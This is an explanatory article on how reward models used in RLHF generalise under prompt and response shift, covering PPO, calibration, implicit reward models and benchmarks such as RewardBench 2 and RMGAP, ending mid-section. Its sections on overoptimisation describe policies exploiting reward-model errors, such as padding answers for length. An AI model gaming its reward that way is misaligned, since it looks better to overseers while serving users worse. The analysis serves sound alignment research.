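# Testing reward models out of distribution, and whether their gains last over several rounds of PPO

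## Reward models, PPO and the two kinds of distribution shift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which answer is better. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two. A network called the reward model learns from these choices to score any response to a prompt. The language model, called the policy in this setting, then learns to write responses that earn high scores. For this last stage, developers have commonly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in limited steps.

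The reward model learns from responses that an earlier model wrote, but during PPO it has to score responses from a policy that keeps changing. Usually nobody checks those scores against human judgments during training.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a family of models built on GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is the best-known early example. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the example answers, using about 13,000 prompts, to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. It trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. It then used PPO to train the SFT model further on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so only the reward model scored the quality of the answers.

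### From preference pairs to scores

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as better. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so OpenAI processed all the pairs from each prompt together instead.

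The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of word probabilities. To connect that number to human choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, a survey of the method, give it in this form, where r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x:

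P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the reward model predicts that an annotator would choose A about 69% of the time.

Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)) over the labelled pairs, where w is the response the annotator preferred and l is the other. If the annotator chose A, the loss on this pair is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17, and the update pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

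The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, proves that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. A raw score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged 0.

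### Pairwise accuracy and its ceiling

The usual test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy on labelled pairs that it has not seen. For N pairs,

accuracy = (1/N) × the number of pairs with r(x, w) > r(x, l)

Random guessing would get 50% accuracy. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores, so scores of 1.2 and 0.4 count the same as scores of 0.41 and 0.40. The size does matter in PPO, where multiplying every score by ten gives a much stronger training signal but leaves accuracy unchanged. Expected calibration error (ECE) partly captures this. If a reward model assigns a probability of 0.69 to its preferred response in a large group of pairs, annotators should agree with it on about 69% of them. ECE is the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy.

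Accuracy on human labels cannot reach 100%, because people do not always agree on the labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, Fudan University, 2024) cites an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers who labelled its data. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), and a separate group who produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. The first figure compares researchers with crowd workers, while the other two compare labellers within one project, so the difference of about ten points between 63% and 72.6% does not show that OpenAI's labels were that much better.

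A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other. If annotators label independently and agree 72.6% of the time, a perfect reward model, which always picks the response that most of them favour, would match a single annotator's label between 72.6% and about 84% of the time. The upper figure holds if the majority is the same size for every pair. The lower one holds if annotators all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest.

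Real preference data seem to lie somewhere in between. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic pairs in different orders and averaged their score gaps. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the response labeled as rejected above the preferred one. The researchers also compared the human labels on validation pairs with GPT-4's. The two matched on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest average gap, 54.4% of pairs with a gap near zero, and only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative gap.

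Wang and colleagues largely treat that last group as mislabelled, but GPT-4 is not a neutral judge and may favour the same kinds of responses as the reward models. Zhao adds that annotators differ in culture, expertise and values, so averaging their labels can erase a real minority view. Whether the labels are wrong or the annotators really disagree, an accuracy of 75% may be close to the best possible on one test set and mediocre on another, so it is safest to compare reward models on the same pairs with the same labels.

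### What PPO maximises

For each prompt x the policy writes a response y, and the frozen reward model scores it. PPO tries to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the response and π₀(y | x) the probability that the SFT model gives to it. The first term pays for a high score. The second charges for drift: a response that the policy has made e² (about 7.4) times as likely as it was under the SFT model costs 2β. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence between policy and SFT model, in nats, and the second term is therefore known as the KL penalty. InstructGPT's main version had a further term that rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well, because plain PPO had made it worse on public language benchmarks.

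Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers, and it keeps the responses in the region where the reward model is accurate.

PPO has another brake, which is easy to confuse with this one. In each update the algorithm compares the new probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) with its probability under the policy that generated the response, and calls the ratio ρ. It also estimates the token's advantage A, which is how much better things turned out than expected. It then maximises

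min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

If ε is 0.2, for example, raising the probability of a good token by more than 20% in one update brings no further gain. Clipping limits how far each update moves from the most recent policy, but many small updates in the same direction can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty limits this total change because it is always measured from the same starting model.

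β sets the strength of the penalty. Zhao derives the exact solution to the objective, leaving aside PPO's approximations. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). For the two earlier responses, whose scores differ by 0.8, this solution multiplies the odds of A against B by about 2.2 at β = 1 and by almost 3,000 at β = 0.1. Lowering β gives the policy more freedom to improve but also magnifies any mistake in the scores, while raising it keeps the policy closer to the SFT model, including that model's strengths and mistakes.

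### Signs of an unstable run

People running PPO first check the KL divergence between the policy and the SFT model. Some rise is normal, because the policy must move away from the SFT model to learn anything. A sudden acceleration, often with jumps up and down, is a warning sign. Wang and colleagues turned off the KL penalty in some experiments to expose this behaviour, and considered a steady, roughly linear rise healthy.

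Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and is calculated as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Fluent, predictable text has low perplexity, so wide swings late in training suggest that the policy's writing is changing abruptly.

The policy in a PPO run maximises a proxy reward, which may keep climbing while people like the responses no better, or like them less. This is overoptimisation, and neither the KL curve nor the proxy reward can reveal it. Detecting it requires a separate measure of quality. Some experiments use human raters, while others use a "gold" reward, the score of a larger, fixed reward model that stands in for the human raters. They plot the gold reward against KL to see where it diverges from the proxy. Raw scores from two different reward models can't be compared directly because their scales differ. An experiment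 that reports only smooth training curves has shown that training was stable, but not that the responses improved.

### Prompt shift and response shift

A reward model can face two kinds of distribution shift. Under prompt shift, the prompts come from a different distribution than its training prompts, as when a model trained on requests for summaries has to score answers to medical questions. Under response shift, the answers come from a different source than those in its training data, though the prompts may be the same. Reward models lose accuracy in experiments that deliberately impose either shift.

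Chaudhari and colleagues describe the same division as two kinds of coverage: the share of all possible prompts for which people gave feedback, and the share of possible responses to those prompts that people judged. Because both shares are tiny, many scoring functions fit the labelled data equally well but give different scores everywhere else, and the training data can't show which one the network has learned. However, their formula for the resulting damage to the policy counts only unfamiliar prompts. It in effect assumes that the scores are right for every possible response to a familiar prompt, and so leaves out the shift in responses that PPO itself causes.

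PPO shifts the distribution of the reward model's inputs even when the prompts stay fixed. Each input is a prompt paired with a response, and the probability of a pair is the probability of the prompt times the probability that the policy gives that response to it. Each PPO update changes only the second factor.

The change is also not random, since PPO pushes the policy toward high scores whether or not they are deserved. Suppose the SFT model writes a certain kind of response once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 0.8 above all other responses, which have equal scores. With β at 0.1, the exact solution above would produce it in about 23% of attempts. A test set of 1,000 pairs from the SFT model would probably contain it once or not at all, so accuracy on that set would look equally good before and after training. Only pairs sampled from the current policy would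 expose the error, and accuracy on such pairs is called on-policy accuracy.

In a more everyday example from Zhao, annotators often prefer longer answers because the short ones leave out a necessary caveat. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and PPO then trains the policy to pad its answers until they are worse, even though length did correlate with preference in the original data. Response shift can also shrink the differences between scores. Wang and colleagues found that once the policy had shifted, their reward model barely distinguished between different responses to the same prompt, which leaves PPO with little to learn from.

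In practice the two shifts often occur together. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on prompts from customers and labellers, while its PPO stage used only customer prompts. OpenAI also kept each customer's data in a single split, so the held-out prompts came from people whose data was not used in training. This is a fair test on new users, but it does little to test new responses because most of the comparisons were between outputs of supervised models.

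### What "several rounds" can mean

The obvious way to address response shift is to update the reward model and then train a policy on it again. Strictly speaking, a round is one such cycle, but people use "several rounds" for three procedures that supply very different amounts of information.

In rounds with new labels, developers sample responses from the latest policy, ask people to compare them, retrain the reward model and run PPO again. OpenAI noted that its reward-model and PPO steps "can be iterated continuously", though only some of its comparisons came from PPO policies. Chaudhari and colleagues call this iterated RLHF, and describe it as effective but slow and expensive. The new labels cover the kind of responses the policy gives at the start of a round, but PPO then changes the policy, and its responses move away from the reward model's training data again.

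*Rounds without new labels.* These rounds update the reward model without new human judgements. Wang and colleagues propose continuing to train it on the old preference pairs while also training it to spread out its scores for new, unlabelled responses from the current policy. This can fix scores that are too close together, but it adds no evidence about which new responses people would prefer, so it may widen the gap in favour of worse responses.

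*Longer training on a frozen reward model* is one long PPO run, even if someone divides it into stages. Response shift builds up, and nothing corrects it. Success would mean that the original reward model generalises well, which is a stronger claim than success with fresh labels would support.

Each round of PPO can start from the SFT model or from the previous round's policy. Restarting from the SFT model resets the KL divergence to zero, so differences between rounds come mainly from the reward model. Continuing from the previous policy saves computation, but a better result in round three may then come from the newer reward model or simply from more PPO. If the KL penalty's reference model is updated each round, a small KL divergence in every round doesn't firmly limit how far the policy ends up from the SFT model.

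## Accuracy when prompts or responses are shifted on purpose

PPO changes the responses but not the prompts, so it matters whether shifted prompts or shifted responses lower a reward model's accuracy more. One test is to alter only the prompts or only the responses in labelled pairs that the model judges well, then measure its accuracy again.

### Translation as a controlled shift

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) shifted prompts and responses by translating them. They tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the language model DeBERTa-v3-large, on pairs of summaries that people had compared. The reward model had been trained on English data of the same kind. The researchers machine-translated the text to be summarised, the two summaries, or all three into French, Spanish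 and German, and kept the original human labels.

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and translating the responses lowered it by 6.6. Translating both lowered it by 7.9, slightly less than the sum of the two losses. The pattern was the same in every language. Accuracy ranged from 70.2% to 70.4% with translated prompts, and from 65.2% (German) to 66.4% (Spanish) with translated responses. But the three languages are all European, so they don't test the model in very different ways, and all the results come from one reward model and one dataset.

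### Confidence under shift

To calculate the ECE, LeVine and colleagues sorted the test pairs into ten bins by the reward model's confidence in its preferred response. They took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then averaged the gaps, weighting each gap by its bin's share of the pairs.

Suppose a test has 100 pairs. On 60 of them, the reward model's confidence averages 65%, and the model gets 39 (65%) right. On the other 40, its confidence averages 95%, but the model gets only 30 (75%) right. The gaps are 0 and 20 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 = 8 points. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so a model whose confidence is too low could also have an ECE of 8 points.

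An ECE of 14.5% on untouched English pairs is already poor. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 87% on English pairs and 86% with translated responses. Translating the responses lowered accuracy by almost seven points but, on this assumption, barely changed confidence. With translated prompts, the same assumption puts confidence at about 81%, so it fell by more than accuracy did, which would explain why the ECE improved.

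Translation shifts the text by only one amount. To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues altered each word with a set probability by deleting it, replacing it with a random word or inserting a random word. At a probability of 25%, a sentence asking whether "this relationship can be fixed or not" became "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". They ran ten trials with different random changes.

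When responses were slightly garbled, accuracy fell more than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With heavier garbling, confidence dropped sharply to near the level of accuracy, and the ECE was lower than on clean English. This good calibration is of little use to PPO, because a model that is 50% confident and right half the time has an ECE of zero, but its scores are no better than chance. The mild shifts are more of a concern, because the model is wrong more often than on clean English and still gives large score gaps. The translation results most resembled those with about 15% of words altered, which is a mild shift.

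### Why changing the prompt may cost so little

Garbling the prompts did much less harm. Even with completely random prompts, accuracy and confidence fell less than LeVine and colleagues had expected.

Part of the reason is how pairwise accuracy works. Any score can be split into a part that depends only on the prompt, a part that depends only on the response, and a part that depends on how the two fit together:

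r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y)

Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so subtracting their scores cancels a(x) and leaves b(w) − b(l) + c(x, w) − c(x, l). Changing the prompt can affect only the two c terms, while changing the responses can affect all four. A reward model that ignored the prompt would lose no accuracy under prompt shift, but it would still be a bad reward model because it could not tell a relevant answer from a well-written answer to a different question.

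Later work suggests that this is a real weakness. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RRM*, argue that ordinary reward-model training has trouble separating preferences that depend on the prompt from prompt-independent features such as length and format. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) similarly splits reward into "prompt-free" and "prompt-related" parts, compares score gaps under the real prompt and under random ones, and uses the prompt-free part to prioritize training pairs. A small loss under prompt shift may therefore mean that the reward model can process prompts in many languages, or that its scores depend little on the prompt. LeVine and colleagues suggest the first explanation for translation, because DeBERTa's pretraining data included many languages. Multilingual pretraining can't explain the results with random prompts, which fit the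 second explanation better.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests the second possibility more directly, on 300 pairs from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. One rewrite made the preferred response much longer but kept its content, stance and topic. Comparing this with other rewrites showed whether a reward model responded to length or to relevance. Reward models trained with the paper's correction for features unrelated to the prompt were insensitive to length and more sensitive to topic.

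### Detecting unfamiliar inputs with the energy score

If a reward model could flag the pairs that are unlike its training data, developers could ignore its scores there or send those pairs to people. LeVine and colleagues adapted a method from image classification called the energy score. For a prompt x and responses A and B it is

E = −log[exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give an energy of about −1.57. Higher scores give lower energy, which the method treats as a sign of familiar input. The method needs only the reward model's outputs, so it can be used when the network's internals and training data are secret.

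The energy score did not distinguish translated pairs from untranslated ones very well. Given one of each at random, the score was higher for the translated pair 63.1% of the time if only the prompt was translated, 72.8% if only the responses were, and 77.1% if both were. (This measure is the AUROC, and guessing would score 50%.) When the threshold was set to classify 95% of one group correctly, the error rate on the other was about 71% for translated responses and 60% when the prompt was translated as well. For translated prompts alone, the reported average is 71.5%, which fits the per-language results only if the 60.88% listed for French is a misprint for 68.88%.

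The formula has a more basic problem in PPO. Adding 2 to both scores lowers the energy by 2 without changing which response is preferred. If the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, their energy falls, and the detector marks them as more familiar. LeVine and colleagues did not test the method on responses from PPO.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) avoids this by defining familiar text without using the reward. It models which next tokens occur in the reward model's training data and penalises the policy for choosing others. This requires access to the training data, which developers do not always release.

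### Explicit and implicit reward models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, with no separate reward model. The trained model still defines a score, because one can ask how much more likely it has made a response than the model it started from:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

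This is an implicit reward model. PPO normally uses an explicit one, which has its own output layer for the score. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the two under separate prompt and response shifts, using Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google.

To test a response shift, Lin and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's preferences between responses from several models. They then kept the test prompts but generated new responses with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and with a Llama-3-8B model that had gone through several rounds of DPO. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs. To test a prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one under both shifts. We can't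 learn much from the experiment about which shift is worse, because Lin and colleagues were comparing the two kinds of reward model and plotted the results without printing the accuracies. The prompt shift also changes the responses, since summaries of news articles are unlike summaries of Reddit posts.

They do print figures for a larger experiment in which prompts and responses changed together. They trained on one of three datasets and tested on that dataset and five others. For Gemma-2B the accuracies were:

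| Training data | Explicit, same dataset | Explicit, other datasets | Implicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 75.3% | 62.2% | 74.6% | 59.2% |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 64.1% | 70.8% | 59.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 77.5% | 65.6% | 74.8% | 62.0% |

Across this model and two 7-billion-parameter models, explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones in 52% of the comparisons on familiar data and over 90% on unfamiliar data. On unfamiliar data, the implicit models were less accurate by about 3 points on average and 7 points at worst.

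Shift accounts for only part of the drop between the "same" and "other" columns, since some datasets are harder or have noisier labels. Comparing different reward models on one test set is safer. On HH-RLHF, the explicit model trained on that dataset scored 70.4%, while the ones trained on UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena scored 58.0% and 54.2%, so training on a different dataset lowered accuracy there. But on Chatbot Arena, the model trained on UltraFeedback scored 74.4% and the one trained on Arena itself scored 74.1%. UltraFeedback is about fifteen times larger, which may have made up for the mismatch.

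Lin and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B with repeated rounds of DPO, using either an explicit or an implicit reward model to label new responses. After two rounds, the model trained with explicit rewards beat GPT-4 in 13.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, an automated test of instruction following, compared with 11.1% for the model trained with implicit rewards.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a reason for the gap and a limit to it. They trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the test set, they then paraphrased or translated only the responses.

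| Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% |

Their explanation is that an implicit reward model depends on the exact words of a response, whereas an explicit one uses the network's internal summary of the whole text, which stays similar when the wording changes. In a small experiment that supports this, they trained both kinds to prefer four phrases of agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", over four phrases of disagreement. On new phrases with the same meanings, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time. Training had led the implicit models to give more probability to particular words and less to others that would have fitted equally well.

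The results on real data are more mixed, and an explicit reward model is not the safer choice under every shift. The explicit models stayed more accurate than the implicit ones after every rewording, but translation lowered their accuracy by more points. Both kinds of model were trained on chat data, and when tested on mathematics and code, the implicit models were more accurate, at 72.0% against 62.1%.

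### New tasks and subjects

Changing the task usually changes both the prompt and the responses. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 shifts, including changes in subject, difficulty, language and context. They trained a LLaMA-30B reward model on one dataset at a time and tested it on another. After training only on Python problems, it picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time.

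Clymer and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows an instruction. They also wrote test pairs in which following the instruction conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one set, the prompt offers the responder $100 to disobey, and reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient response. Accuracy averaged 66% across all the shifts.

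Many of these errors followed a pattern. Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a simple rule that always picks the response with lower perplexity under the original language model. The two agreed on 70% of test examples, so the reward model matched this rule more often than it chose the right answer. But it had not necessarily learned the rule from its training data. Its mistakes overlapped with the rule's only slightly more when low perplexity had been a better guide in training (a correlation of 0.2). The researchers think it may instead have picked up features common in internet text, such as a helpful or agreeable tone.

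Larger models did better on the broad changes of task and subject, but not on the pairs designed to expose a wrong rule. Calibration was also poor, and standard fine-tuning had a calibration error of 0.37 on the 15 hardest shifts. This measure squares the gaps and weights every bin equally, so the figure is not comparable with LeVine and colleagues' ECE.

The 84% also depended on how the test pairs were made. Most match a clearly good response with a clearly bad one, which ChatGPT often wrote to violate the instruction. Razin and colleagues trained explicit reward models on 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. The models were 97% accurate on new pairs from the same dataset but 49% accurate on UltraFeedback's chat pairs. In ordinary chat data both responses may be decent, and being able to detect a wrong calculation does not help much in choosing between them.

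LeVine and colleagues describe Clymer's shifts as changing prompts and responses together, which is true of most of the shifts but not all. One translates only the input into Spanish, and another translates only the output. Clymer and colleagues included the output version in their set of 15 hard shifts and left out the input version. This agrees with the translation results but supports them only weakly, because they also chose the set for variety.

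### Whether newer reward models show the same pattern

Razin and colleagues confirm on newer models that changing only the responses lowers accuracy, as the 2023 study found. The drop was 6.5 to 10.7 points for their explicit reward models. They never changed only the prompts, so they can't confirm the other half of the 2023 finding, that response shift lowers accuracy more than prompt shift does.

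*Reward Auditor* (2025) changes prompts and responses separately on a range of newer reward models, and its results do not fit the earlier pattern. For the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model on chat questions, it reports accuracy differences of 0.15 to 0.43 for altered prompts and less than 0.05 in either direction for restyled responses. The table's caption labels these differences "improvements", which leaves their direction unclear. The results suggest that whether prompt or response changes affect accuracy more depends on which changes a researcher picks. They do not cleanly contradict the earlier pattern, though, partly because a change of style may be much milder than a translation.

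*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also finds that reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss lose accuracy on unseen inputs. It attributes this to large differences in the size of the network's internal representations, rather than to prompts or responses in particular. The claim that response shift does more harm than prompt shift is still based mainly on LeVine and colleagues' single DeBERTa model.

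### Changed labels and the difference from PPO

Their comparison is also biased, because translating the summaries can change which one is better, while translating the prompt rarely does. For instance, people may have preferred one summary for its clear wording, and the translation may have made both equally clumsy. The original label then no longer holds, and a reward model that judges the translations correctly is marked wrong.

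If translation reversed the right answer in a random share f of the pairs, a reward model that was truly 72.3% accurate would appear to lose 0.446 × f in accuracy. A share of only about 15% would explain the whole 6.6-point loss, even if the reward model's true accuracy had not changed. Random word changes carry the same risk, and LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not hold when most of the words have changed.

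Razin and colleagues checked 40 of their 400 paraphrases by hand and judged that 39 had kept their meaning, and GPT-5 mini flagged only 9 of the full 400 as changing it. Even if each of the nine reversed the label of a different pair, that would account for about 2.3 of the 6.5 points lost, so most of the loss looks real. But the check covered only meaning, and using GPT-4.1 to write all the paraphrases may have removed differences in style that had decided some of the original preferences. *reWordBench* (2025) is more careful about this, using only changes that should preserve the meaning or at least the ranking, and leading reward models still did substantially worse.

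Lin and colleagues collected new labels for their Llama-3 responses, which avoids relying on outdated ones. But two responses from the same model are often closer in quality than two from different models, so accuracy can fall because the choice is harder, even if the text is familiar.

None of these changes closely resembles what PPO does, since a policy in training doesn't switch to French or insert random words. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a gradual drift away from the reward model's training data, which can make its scores miscalibrated and easier to exploit. Translation and random word changes are also made without regard to the score, so they produce both overrated and underrated responses, whereas PPO favours the overrated ones. The 65.7% accuracy on translated responses could therefore understate the reward model's accuracy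 on a policy that still writes fluent English, or overstate it on one that exploits a particular flaw. Lin and colleagues' test on the DPO-trained Llama-3 model comes closer, since those responses came from a policy already optimised for preferences. But that policy had not been optimised against the reward model under test, so its responses were not selected for that model's mistakes.

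## Benchmarks and stress tests on unfamiliar prompts and responses

When researchers alter existing response pairs, they can't be sure the original labels still hold. Newer benchmarks use new prompts and check the answers directly, while stress tests focus on the pairs a reward model is most likely to fail on.

### The construction of RewardBench 2

RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models, took its prompts from existing evaluations of language models, and by early 2025 the best reward models scored 95% or more on it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are questions that people asked chatbots, most of them previously unreleased, which the WildChat project collected with the users' consent. The safety prompts come from an existing dataset about when a model should decline a request, and the researchers wrote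 the prompts for the Ties domain with some help from AI.

In every subset except Ties, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model succeeds only if it scores the right answer highest. Twenty language models wrote most of the answers.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | Highest score in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some of them deliberate | 87.2% |
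| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | The result is incorrect | 89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | They comply when the model should decline | 96.9% |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | They are incorrect, but several other answers are right | 90.6 (combined score) |

The checks differed by domain. Two language models had to agree on whether an answer was factually accurate, a program tested whether it obeyed the added rule, and the researchers checked every mathematics problem by hand. For Focus, a language model altered the prompt slightly, and an answer to the altered prompt served as a wrong answer to the original. For a prompt about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one wrong answer describes how the bombings affected international relations.

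Focus is a useful check on whether reward models ignore the prompt, which was one possible interpretation of the translation experiments. Unless the wrong answers can be recognized by their style alone, a score of 98.4% means the best reward models can detect when an answer doesn't address the question.

Ties has prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. Its score depends on whether every right answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, and on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to "red", 1.6 to "green" and 1.5 to "brown". It ranks both right answers above the wrong one, but a policy trained on it with PPO would gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" (0.4) than from "brown" to "green" (0.1).

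### Scoring one right answer in four

Reward models score lower when they choose from four answers than when they choose from two. If a reward model scores the right answer above any given wrong answer 90% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it picks the right answer out of four 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time.

The results of the three comparisons are not independent, because all three involve the same right answer. That answer may lose several comparisons at once if the reward model underrates it. With 90% accuracy in each comparison, the best-of-four score can be anywhere from 70%, if the losses never coincide, to 90%, if they always do. With random scores, the right answer wins each comparison half the time, which would give an expected best-of-four score of 12.5% if the results were independent, but the expected score is 25%.

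Malik and colleagues report that the leading models on RewardBench score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2. In RewardBench 2, models pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two, but a reward model with 95% accuracy on pairs would still score at least 85% if the material were equally hard. The change in format can therefore explain at most about ten points of the drop, and most of the rest probably comes from harder questions and answers.

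The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so the 160 prompts with precise instructions count as much as the 495 in Focus. With only those 160 prompts, the domain's top score of 66.3% has a standard error of almost 4 points, so chance could account for its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was second at 61.9%.

### Leading scores

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average in the 2025 paper, at 84.1. It also scored highest on Focus and precise instructions. A 72-billion-parameter model from Contextual AI was second with an average of 82.1 and led on factuality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge, was best at mathematics but averaged 79.5.

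*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) still uses the benchmark as one of its five main tests. Newer reward models do not always match the 2025 leader's score of 84.1. The best result in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) was 74.4, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. That paper compares training methods and does not aim for a record, so 84.1 may no longer be the highest score. Its best reward model based on Qwen3-8B scored 53.2, while Skywork's version of the same base model had scored 78.4 a year earlier. A good base model is not enough without good training data and methods. A high score also does not guarantee a good PPO run, as Malik and colleagues found in their own experiments.

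### RMGAP and answers that suit only one prompt

In RewardBench 2, a wrong answer is wrong no matter who asks the question. But people can want different answers to the same question, so a reward model also has to score answers by how well they fit the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with responses that are right for one prompt and wrong for another.

The starting prompts came from public datasets for chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each prompt had four response styles, defined on five scales: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each scale has five levels, and any two styles had to differ by at least eight levels in total, for example by two levels on four scales. A pool of seven language models wrote a response in each style. A language model then read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, intended to fit only that response.

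One set is about what armed robbery is. A terse, formal response is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community workshop. Zhou and Li then had language models paraphrase each new prompt twice. The benchmark has 1,097 sets, each with four responses and twelve prompts.

Each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the others, so a reward model can't do well by judging general quality. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time and get exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on best of four. It would also score perfectly on consistency, which Zhou and Li define as giving the same full ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt, so consistency is meaningful only together with accuracy.

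| Reward model | Pairs | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as a verifier | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |

Of the 24 setups Zhou and Li tested, the Skywork model was the most accurate on pairs and Qwen3-235B on best of four. The Skywork model scored 49.2% on best of four, well above the 34% expected if its comparisons were independent. The two large general models were about as accurate as the Skywork model, but a paraphrase usually changed their ranking. Within the Tülu 3 family, the explicit reward model got 62.7% of pairs right and the DPO-trained implicit one got 55.4%, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' results on unfamiliar data.

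It is hard to say how bad 49% is, because the intended answer may not always be the one most people would choose. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, two of them reviewed the results, and GPT-5.1 settled disagreements. The researchers inspected a random 20% of the sets. DeepSeek-V3.2 was both a reviewer and one of the models tested, which could have raised its score.

### Searching for disagreement

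A fixed test set contains many pairs that all good reward models judge correctly, so those pairs do little to distinguish the models. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead searched for pairs on which two reward models disagree most.

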